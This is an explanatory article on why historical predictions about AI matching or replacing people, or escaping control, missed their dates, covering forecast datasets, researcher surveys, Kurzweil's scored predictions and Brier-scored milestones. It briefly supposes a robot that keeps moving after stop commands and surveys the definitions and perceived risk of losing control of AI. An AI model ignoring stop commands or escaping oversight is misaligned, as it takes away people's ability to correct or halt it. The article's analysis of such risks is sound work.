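# Why predictions that machines would overtake people failed, and whether safeguards explain it

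## What was predicted, and the ways a prediction can fail

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with machines that do tasks for which people need thought, such as playing chess, translating a letter or reading an X-ray. Since the field took shape in the 1950s, its founders, and later executives, philosophers and journalists, have predicted when machines would match or overtake people. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human powers of thought. Many such dates have passed without anyone building such a machine.

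Some people think these predictions failed because the machines were not good enough. Others credit the engineers, operators and lawmakers who kept capable machines within limits. Still others worry that no machine able to get past those limits has yet tested them, so the lack of trouble so far is weak evidence about the future. Which explanation fits depends on what the forecaster claimed.

### Ability, replacement and loss of control

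Armstrong and Sotala name several important questions about AI: whether anyone can build it, when, whether it will be dangerous, and whether it will replace humans. In everyday talk of machines "taking over", people treat these as one question, although answering one does not answer the others.

An ability prediction is a claim that machines will do a task as well as or better than people by some date. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made one in 1957 when he said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A replacement prediction is a claim that machines will take over a task or job from people. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) cites one from 2011, that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton likewise inferred from a machine's skill that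 it would replace people when he advised in 2016 that we stop training radiologists. A loss-of-control prediction is a claim that machines will act against their makers' wishes in ways the makers cannot stop. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early warning of this kind in 1960.

Simon distinguished between what machines could do and whether they would replace people, though people who quote him rarely do. His best-known sentence, from 1960, is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the surrounding passage. In it, Simon says this would be technologically possible, but that for economic reasons people would keep the work in which machines had the smallest advantage: manual jobs in rough surroundings, driving earth-moving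 equipment, and services that need a face-to-face meeting.

The reasoning is the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can draft ten letters or clean two rooms in an hour, and a person can draft one letter or clean one room. In the time it takes to clean a room, the machine could draft five letters and the person only one, so a firm short of machines will have the machine draft letters and the person clean rooms. The ability claim is then true, since the machine is better at both tasks, but the replacement claim is true only for the letters. This depends on machine time being scarce. If the firm can run a second machine for less than the person's wage, it will use that machine to clean the rooms.

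In later surveys of researchers, the question was meant to include this distinction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved to 2116, even though a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. In the newest round, which researchers answered in December 2024, the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

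Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They suggest, among other things, that some respondents took the question about occupations to be about adoption, despite the instruction. If so, even specialists confuse a machine's ability to do a job with its replacing the people who do it, while reading a question written to prevent that confusion. This explanation is a guess, and the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. For example, respondents had to think through particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before giving a date for the automation of all occupations.

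The definition of "human-level" also matters. The questionnaire behind *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Its designers later conceded that "most" could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do. A machine that could do many specialised desk jobs but could not clean, cook or drive might pass on the first reading and fail on the second.

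Loss of control has no settled meaning either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter and requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". A program that ignores a stop command for an hour, until an engineer unplugs it, arguably meets the first definition but clearly not the second. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds further differences. Some definitions refer to human oversight rather than control, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", not one that surpasses human intelligence.

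*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that much of this literature never establishes what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition people can lose control without any machine gaining it, for instance if a failing automated system disrupts the food supply, and the paper concludes that such losses have long been possible. A forecast of loss of control in this sense describes something that requires far less than superintelligence and may already be familiar, whereas the International AI Safety Report uses the term for something much rarer. How much an uneventful decade counts against a forecast therefore depends on which sense the forecaster meant.

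Surveys usually ask about catastrophe separately from ability and replacement. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 round, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The wording could also include people deliberately using AI to do harm, so the forecast is not only about loss of control.

### Safeguards and controllability

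A safeguard is a design feature, operating rule or law meant to limit what a machine does or where people use it. Examples include a fence around a robot, a rule that a doctor must approve a computer's diagnosis, and a law that keeps driverless cars off certain roads. Controllability is how far people can direct, correct or stop a machine.

A machine can have safeguards without being controllable, or the reverse. A strong fence still holds a robot whose off switch has broken, and a pocket calculator needs no safeguards although anyone can switch it off. Controllability is also a matter of degree. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. An off switch provides only the intervention, so it is of no use if nobody notices the fault in time. They add that control is relative to a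 person and a level, so a factory manager may have control of a machine while the worker standing next to it has none.

### How a prediction fails

The plainest reason for a missed date is a capability shortfall: the machine could not do the task.

A prediction can also fail because people do not use a machine that can do the task. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of a method from the products that firms build on it, and both from the slower process of adoption and adaptation. A technology can stall at any of these points. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the day when AI does even half of them. It estimates a 25% chance that the gap will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than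 ten. For comparison, the personal computer took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most of them. These are one writer's estimates, but the definition is useful because it includes delays with different causes. Regulatory barriers, which the post counts among those causes, are safeguards by the definition above. But releasing a product and training it for a particular office take time whether or not anyone is worried about safety, so safeguards cannot explain the whole delay.

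A safeguard may also limit a machine while it is in use, such as a trading program that stops when its losses reach a limit its owners set.

Some predicted events happen late. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. A late success shows that the task was possible, but it does not explain the delay. How much a late event counts against a forecaster depends on how confident the forecaster was, which old forecasts seldom record. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that forecasters who are right half the time have done well if they stated 50% confidence and badly if they stated 90%.

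Finally, some predictions cannot fairly be marked wrong because the forecaster never made them or never made them clear. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article, which gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and describes feats far beyond the abilities of the robot it was about. He also cautions that hindsight may have influenced Minsky's later account of his 1970 views. It is safer to leave the quotation out and judge Minsky by the predictions he published under his own name.

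Vagueness is as much of a problem as misquotation. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a chess computer would count, or a machine that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else. Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting a falsifiable claim from each prediction and judging it by the original wording, not by the author's later explanations. They warn against making a disliked claim stronger, or a favoured one weaker, in the process.

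Other predictions have not failed, because they are conditional and their conditions have not been met. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a 1994 scenario in which mass unemployment follows if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. Full employment in a year when no such AI exists does not refute that prediction. Many loss-of-control predictions are also conditional, because they concern machines more capable than any yet built. It would be unfair to dismiss them as failed, but people can go on making them indefinitely unless they say which machine would satisfy the condition.

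### Which explanations fit which claims

Of these ways to fail, three are causes, and they do not fit every kind of prediction equally well.

| Cause | Ability | Replacement | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine was not able | Explains the failure | Explains the failure | Explains it, if the machine lacked the means to resist or evade its makers |
| People did not use it | Does not explain it: an idle machine may still be able | Explains the failure | Explains it, while the machine stays off |
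| A safeguard limited it | Explains it only if it slowed the research | Can explain it | Can explain it |

People get the entry for safeguards and ability wrong more often than any other. No program beat the chess champion in 1967, and safeguards on the use of chess programs can't be the reason, because no program that year played well enough to win even if every restriction on where a computer might play had been lifted.

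A safeguard can delay ability if it deprives researchers of computing power, money or permission to experiment. It can also do so indirectly. If the law keeps driverless cars off public roads, for example, they gather less of the experience their engineers need to improve them. But it is hard for a safeguard to make a prediction about ability fail, and the forecast's wording can make it harder. For individual tasks, Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to, and they told respondents to ignore whether it would choose to. The prediction would therefore still be true if a laboratory could build the system but declined to. Their question about high-level machine intelligence also assumed that science would continue without major disruption, so a sweeping ban on research would violate that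 assumption rather than prove the forecast wrong.

### Would it have happened without the safeguard?

A safeguard explains why a prediction failed if the predicted event would have happened without the safeguard. Otherwise, the prediction failed for some other reason.

Armstrong and colleagues proposed a related test, the counterfactual resiliency check, which involves imagining that history had gone a little differently and asking whether a forecaster's model would still have held. They tried it on Robin Hanson's model, which dates the next great transformation of society from the timing of earlier ones such as farming and industry. Industry might plausibly have come much later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves, so the model depends more on accident than it first appears to. They offer the check as a way of finding where people disagree, not as a proof, and the same caution applies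 to asking about a single safeguard. Nobody can rerun the past, but people can look at places that lacked the safeguard, occasions when it broke down, and records of how often it had to act.

An imaginary factory buys a robot arm on a wheeled base and keeps it inside a steel cage. On the day it arrives, three employees predict what it will do in the next five years. One expects it to fit wiring as well as the electricians do. Another expects it to take over the porters' job of carrying parts across the hall. The third expects it to keep running after someone orders it to stop, and to injure a worker. Five years later, none of this has happened.

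Without the cage, the robot still could not fit wiring, because its gripper cannot handle thin cable, so the ability prediction failed through a capability shortfall. Whether the cage kept the porters in work depends on facts that the employees would have to look up. It did if the robot carries parts reliably inside the cage and would be cheaper than the porters outside it. If the robot drops every fifth part, or would cost more than the porters, the cage does not explain why they kept their jobs.

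The prediction of injury assumes that the robot will disobey and that it will reach someone. A cage affects only whether it reaches someone. Suppose the log records that the arm kept moving after a stop command three times and hit the bars with workers on the other side. Then the cage prevented injuries, and the prediction was right about disobedience. If the log records that the arm stopped on every command, the cage was never tested, and nobody knows whether it would hold.

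The comparison needs care even in this simple case, because without a cage the factory's insurer might have refused to allow the robot, or the workers might have kept away from it. The cage may be the reason the factory could use the robot, in which case it both enabled and limited the replacement of workers.

Two obstacles can also be present at once. The robot could not fit wiring, and the cage also kept it from the electricians' bench. Removing the cage would have changed nothing, so by this test the gripper explains the failure. This doesn't show that the cage was useless, because it might be the only thing keeping a robot with a better gripper from the bench. Five years with the old gripper cannot show whether the cage would be enough.

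## Predictions from 1950 to 2012 and how they came out

The most quoted early predictions about AI came from a few people who were building the field or working close to it. Besides Simon and Minsky, they include Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, and I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist. The table lists six of their predictions, all about ability. It counts a generation as 25 years and, where nobody has yet built the predicted machine, the delay up to October 2026.

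| Who and when | What a machine would do | Due | Reached | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Pass for a person 30% of the time in the imitation game | 2000 | By 2025 | Up to 25 |
| Simon, 1957 | "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | 1997 | 30 |
| Simon, 1960 | "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Not yet | 46 so far |
| Good, 1962 | Design a better machine than itself and set off an "explosive development in science" | 1978 | Not yet | 48 so far |
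| Good, 1965 | "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" | 2000 | Not yet | 26 so far |
| Minsky, 1967 | Leave "few compartments of intellect" outside its realm | About 1992 | Arguable | 34 if reached now |

The wording of Simon's, Good's and Minsky's predictions comes from the originals that Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down. Turing's figure comes from Armstrong and Sotala.

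In the imitation game, or Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing thought that in about fifty years a machine would fool the average interrogator 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute games when it was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona. Some earlier programs had passed 30% under other rules, so the delay may be a few years shorter than the table suggests.

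### The founders' reasoning

Simon's chess forecast was one of several he made in the same 1957 talk. He also expected that within ten years a computer would discover an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued. Those two are harder to judge, since someone has to decide which theorems are important and which critics count. People remember the chess forecast best, probably because a match against the champion could settle it.

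Simon still thought his forecast was justified with three years to go, according to Burck (1964) in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune* magazine. Burck also wrote that no chess program could yet play much better than an advanced novice. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that already beat him consistently, but chess is a far more complex game.

Some early researchers cared so much about chess because, according to a 1983 history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought. If they had been right, the machine that won in 1997 should have been able to do much more than play chess, but it could not. The win therefore bears out Simon's narrow forecast, though it came later than he predicted, but it is evidence against the reasoning that made the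 broader forecasts look plausible.

Good gave the most detailed prediction. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years, which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

In his 1962 forecast, he argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He gave a single year, 1978, as the date and put the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7, plus or minus 1.0, in dollars, which is about $500 million, with a range from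 $50 million to $5 billion.

Good's predicted date for machines overtaking people moved later. In 1962 he put it 16 years away. In 1965 he wrote only that an "ultraintelligent machine" was more probable than not within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was then 24 years away.

Minsky hedged more than his reputation suggests. In 1961, he wrote that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. Burck reports that Minsky predicted computers would be smarter than people in many ways in thirty years. Minsky also expected a machine capable of reasonable conversation in ten years, or in five if researchers worked hard, and possibly never if they loafed. His 1967 prediction in the table is bolder, but whether today's programs satisfy it depends on what counts as a compartment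 of intellect and how many count as "few".

### Misquotations and doubters

Popular lists of failed predictions usually quote Simon's 1960 sentence without the surrounding passage on comparative advantage. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had a machine of general human-level intelligence in mind. The lists also tend to include the forecast that *Life* attributed to Minsky, which the table leaves out because he denied making it.

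Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the *Life* article, said the reporter described it hurrying from office to office without ever seeing a demonstration. The team had not given him one, Raphael said, because it was changing computer systems at the time. Minsky later said that in those days he shared the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine would take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, or McCarthy offering a similar one before 1977. He also cites a later account that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. The founders may therefore have remembered themselves as more cautious than they were.

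Others at the time were not persuaded. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to convince John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, that he underrated computers. Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said on the same panel that recognising patterns and understanding language might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He wrote that this left perhaps 15 years for people and computers to work as partners, though the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

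In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the most substantial criticism of the early optimism. Most early AI papers gave no view on how fast the field would advance. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it than those who expected a revolution. If so, the surviving quotations make the field look more optimistic than it was.

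### The survey of 1972

The earliest known survey of specialists gives some support to that suspicion. In 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie published the results of a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of respondents expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50.

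Nobody had built such a system by 1992 or 2022, so nearly three in five respondents chose a date that turned out too early. Still, only about a quarter chose a timescale like the famous ones from Simon and Good. The median respondent chose 50 years, according to *Michie and overoptimism* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. That is not much more optimistic than the answers researchers gave in similar surveys four decades later.

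The survey is limited evidence about the founders' generation. Respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who thought 35 years likely may have rounded up to 50. Nobody appears to have asked how confident they were. By 1972 many researchers had seen promising methods fail on larger problems, so the same people might have given much earlier dates in 1960.

The poll also covered the risk of a "takeover" by AI, which makes it one of the first measurements of opinion on loss of control. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, respondents were roughly divided between calling the risk negligible and calling it substantial, and far fewer called it overwhelming. They were judging a risk with no deadline, so events since then cannot show which group was right.

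Shannon wrote in 1963 that, judging by the machines of the day, that bridge was a long way off, "if we ever have to cross" it. Some of his colleagues discussed the dangers in public. In 1972, ten AI researchers, including Michie and McCarthy, met at Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work (Powell, 2023). They predicted risks but put off doing anything about them until machines were more capable. They also claimed it was too early to speculate, which Powell argues was disingenuous.

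### After the first disappointment

Muehlhauser places the peak of early optimism between 1956 and 1973. A second wave of optimism followed in the early 1980s, centered on expert systems. These programs apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. One of them helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

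There is little sign that the leaders of the expert-systems boom promised human-level AI, though people sometimes count the boom as another failed promise of it. The search behind the best-known collection of AI forecasts found only three for human-level machines published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended the growth in computing power until it matched an estimate for the brain, and had little to do with expert systems. Researchers also warned each other about inflated expectations. They introduced the term "AI winter", for a collapse of interest and funding, at a panel in 1984, when the boom was near its height.

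### The 95 dated forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of predictions made from 1950 to 2012, which includes 95 dates for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

Forecasters stated their predictions in different ways, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the middle of a range, or the year given with a 50% probability. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or only for superintelligent AI, he used that date unadjusted.

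The predicted dates vary widely. Leaving out forecasts for dates after 2100, Armstrong and colleagues found a standard deviation of 26 years, which is roughly how far a typical forecast lay from the average. Two experts' forecasts were often fifty years apart. Over a third of the forecasts placed the event 15 to 25 years after they were made.

Forecasters do tend to choose this distance, but we can only guess at their motive. A cynical explanation is that it is close enough to make their work sound important and too far away for anyone to check during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death. This counts against another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

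The 2012 analysis is best known for claiming that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, but that claim came from an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not classify anyone as an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a forecast, and "expert authority" was one of its eight possible entries. There were 62 such entries and 33 others, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. An expert who gave an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a layman who relied on an expert could be counted as an expert. Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were each in both groups.

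Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid part of the analysis with people grouped by what they worked on. The table combines his figures with median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human thought. The median is the date by which half the forecasters in a group thought AI would more likely than not exist.

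| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts over 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups' forecasts differed by decades. Only six futurists and six "others" contributed forecasts after 2000, so a few unusual individuals could have skewed those groups' results, but the gap between the 13 AGI researchers and the 16 other AI researchers is harder to explain that way. This doesn't mean that any group was more accurate. The people working directly on general AI may know more about it, or they may have chosen that work because they already thought success was near.

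In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) acknowledges the mistake but maintains the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. He cites their disagreement with one another, the many predicted dates that have passed, and psychological research on when expertise works. That research finds that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI faces the problem once and may wait decades for the answer. The disagreement is strong evidence on its own, because two forecasts fifty years apart cannot both be close. But it shows only that many individual forecasts must be wrong, and the middle of the distribution could still be accurate.

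### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil's predictions allow a different kind of test because many of them were specific and set for a near date. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split that description into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a random order, and one finished all 172. Because 2009 seemed to be a round figure, ten years after publication, a statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

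The volunteers made 531 assessments. They judged a statement true in 146, weakly true in 82, weakly false in 73 and false in 172, and could not classify it in 58. Armstrong and colleagues report the first two categories together as 42%, which would rise to 48% without the unclassifiable cases. A separate group of online volunteers was harsher and rated 57% false or weakly false, but their assessments were neither blinded nor randomised.

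Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions as correct. On another occasion he reported 127 out of 147, or 86%. The blogger Luu, who has graded several well-known futurists, notes that 12 of those 127 were only "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. Luu also graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which a magazine-style article had cited to support the 86% figure, and scored 7% of them as correct.

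Scores of 94%, 86%, 42% and 7% for one man are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the different lists of predictions. Much of the gap must come from how generously each marker reads vague sentences. The volunteers had to judge whether a prediction would have been useful to someone planning ahead in 1999, which is a stricter test than whether it sounds right afterwards. They also had no stake in the result. Their score is the most trustworthy of the four, although there were only nine volunteers and they disagreed among themselves.

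Armstrong and colleagues call 42% an impressive score because many of the predictions were quite specific and some failed for that reason. One was that people would be pooling idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. They are less impressed by how Kurzweil marked himself, because a forecaster who counts his misses as hits cannot learn from them.

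Luu traces many of the misses to the habit of assuming exponential growth almost everywhere and rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be growing by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual growth at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide growth coming from poorer countries catching up. Computing power did grow roughly as Kurzweil's method requires, at least for a time, and Armstrong and colleagues credit that trend for much of his success as a forecaster.

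Few of these statements are relevant to whether machines would outdo people. Many describe which devices people would be using, and such a statement may be false because nobody could build the device or because nobody wanted it. The overall score does not distinguish between these two reasons.

### Why there is no overall failure rate

Of the 95 AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 whose dates had passed by 2012. All 15 had failed, so the failure rate is 16% if it includes forecasts that were not yet due and 100% if it excludes them.

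Neither number means much, because all 95 forecasts concern a single event that had not happened by 2012. Every forecast whose date had passed was therefore a failure, and the rest were undecided. If one person in 1990 had predicted human-level AI for 2000 and another for 2050, only the first would have counted as a failure in 2012, even if the second turns out to be just as wrong. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that failed predictions are disproportionately early and short-range. This difference also weakens an argument in the 2012 paper, which found the failed forecasts uncannily similar to the rest and suggested that the newer ones might suffer from the same errors.

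The sample is also narrow. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person, which left 65 forecasts. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a circle of futurists who had known one another since the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (He lists another 29 as "other", which brings the total to 75, so either a count is wrong or the share is nearer 61%.) The circle of futurists included a co-founder of MIRI, which commissioned the search, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. People with contacts in other parts of computer science might have found quite different forecasts.

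Even a wider search would find only what people chose to publish. People who expect thinking machines in fifteen years are more likely to write about it than people who expect little for a century. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this bias makes public statements too optimistic by less than a decade. A larger bias, of around two decades, comes from asking groups selected for optimism, such as people who took up AI research because they believed in it.

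Surveys also reach people who have nothing exciting to announce, so comparing them with public statements gives a rough check for bias. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. Three surveys gave later dates than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One gave a date two years earlier, and the other three fell within the range of the statements. These results fit a modest bias toward early dates in public statements, but they are far from proof because the groups were only loosely matched.

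The founders of AI who published dates were unusually optimistic. Six forecasts from before 1980 all placed AI less than 30 years ahead, which was the median distance for the whole collection. If each forecast had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. Forecasts from 1980 to 2000 look much like those made after 2000.

Small choices in interpreting the forecasts also change the results. Under Armstrong's rule, a forecast made in 2000 that AI would come "within about 100 years" is dated 2050, the middle of the range, while one that said "in about 100 years" is dated 2100, though both forecasters may well have meant the same thing. Forecasters may also have had different machines in mind. When Kruel asked about AI "roughly as good as humans", the AI researcher Pei Wang took this to mean a program that processes information on the same principles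 as people do, regardless of what it can accomplish. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, changed the question to when machines could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

Pooling other kinds of prediction would not help. Kurzweil's 172 statements would outnumber all 95 dated forecasts, so a single book would determine the result. Forecasters also differ in how bold they are. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score, largely because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's rash ones, while the physicist Michio Kaku gets 3%. A failure rate for "AI predictions" would therefore depend mostly on the mix of cautious and daring people in the sample.

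## Forecasts since 2016 that have been scored

The founders of AI rarely attached probabilities to the dates they predicted. Since 2016, several groups have asked forecasters to estimate the probability of precisely described events, and the deadlines for some of those events have now passed.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 8.6% and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. If it does not happen, the score is less than 0.01. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 would have done better to answer 50% to every question.

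Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If one of ten unlikely events happens, someone who gave each a 10% chance averages 0.09, which is better than the 0.10 of someone who ruled them all out. Comparing scores from different sets of questions makes little sense, though, because anyone can score well on events that are easy to predict.

### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked about human-level machines and about when 32 narrower milestones, from winning at poker to writing a bestseller, would become feasible. Each respondent saw only four of these milestones, chosen at random, so each median reflects a few dozen answers.

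Levermore (2023) checked the milestones in February 2023. A milestone counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could reach it within a year, so he allowed for that year by using the researchers' forecasts for only the first five and a half years. He estimated that they expected about 9 of the 32 milestones to become feasible in that period, and judged that 10 had happened. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

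Levermore also rescored the forecasts with all the dates moved. Making every expected wait 1.2 times as long gives a score of 0.25, and 1.5 times as long gives 0.26 or 0.27 (he reports both figures). Shortening the waits by the same factors gives 0.24 and 0.29. So the group did not generally expect milestones too early or too late.

The totals match partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The median researcher had given eight milestones at least an even chance of happening by Levermore's cut-off. Four of them had happened: winning at poker, sorting very long lists, grouping images of unfamiliar objects and answering simple factual questions. The four that had not were beating the best StarCraft players, beating the best Angry Birds players, learning half the Atari games to a beginner's standard in twenty minutes, and folding laundry as well as a shop employee. The other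 six milestones that had happened all did so before their median forecast date of 2026. Five of these involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python programs, and the sixth was generating video from a new angle.

It is less clear that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones at random and got a worse score, 0.31, which suggests that they did, but he shuffled them only once. Someone who knew only that about 9 of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each milestone a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The researchers' judgments about individual tasks therefore seem to have barely improved their score.

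Part of that poor score comes from Levermore's rounding, which treated any probability between 10% and 49% as 10%. Six of the twenty milestones in that range happened, and each added a penalty of 0.81. By his own rough estimates, the average probability for those twenty was nearer 20%, and using that figure would lower the score to about 0.19.

Safeguards on the use of machines can't explain the misses, because the question was about what was feasible, not what anyone would choose to build. It is also hard to think of a safety rule that would have slowed progress at Angry Birds. Lack of interest is more likely to have affected the count, because Levermore included only what developers had shown in public, and a laboratory might have been able to beat the best players within a year but never tried. He therefore thinks his count is conservative, and puts the true number between 7 and 15 with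 90% confidence.

### The forecasts that fell due in 2026

Fifteen of the milestones had a median of ten years, which ran out in the middle of 2026. Levermore had already judged six of them reached. The other nine were:

- translating speech after learning the language from subtitled films
- reading aloud as well as a voice actor
- playing an unfamiliar computer game after ten minutes' practice
- beating professional testers at all Atari games
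- outrunning the fastest people over 5 kilometres with a two-legged robot
- assembling any LEGO set
- composing a Top 40 song
- producing a song that passes for Taylor Swift's
- working out the physical laws of a virtual world

His verdicts date from early 2023, so they are a poor guide to what machines can do now. Nobody seems to have rescored all nine since, so six out of fifteen is a minimum.

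Even that minimum is close to what half of the researchers expected. One half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half gave the chance that it would be reached within 10, 20 or 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports both sets of answers. For the same fifteen milestones, the second group's median chances of success within ten years average 42%, or between six and seven successes. If Levermore's judgements are right, machines had roughly met that expectation more than three years before the deadline.

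Some of the nine depend on how one reads the question. In 2020 the AI laboratory DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari test set. Levermore still marked "all Atari games" as not reached, and there are hundreds of Atari games, but the researchers in 2016 may well have had the standard set in mind. A later survey suggests a delay in imitating a popular musician. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 researchers gave this at least a 50% chance of happening by 2028.

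The largest error was about the Putnam competition, an annual mathematics exam for undergraduates in North America. The researchers were asked when a machine would do as well as the best entrants, and their median answer was 35 years, or 2051. Those who answered the other version of the question gave a 5% chance of this happening within ten years.

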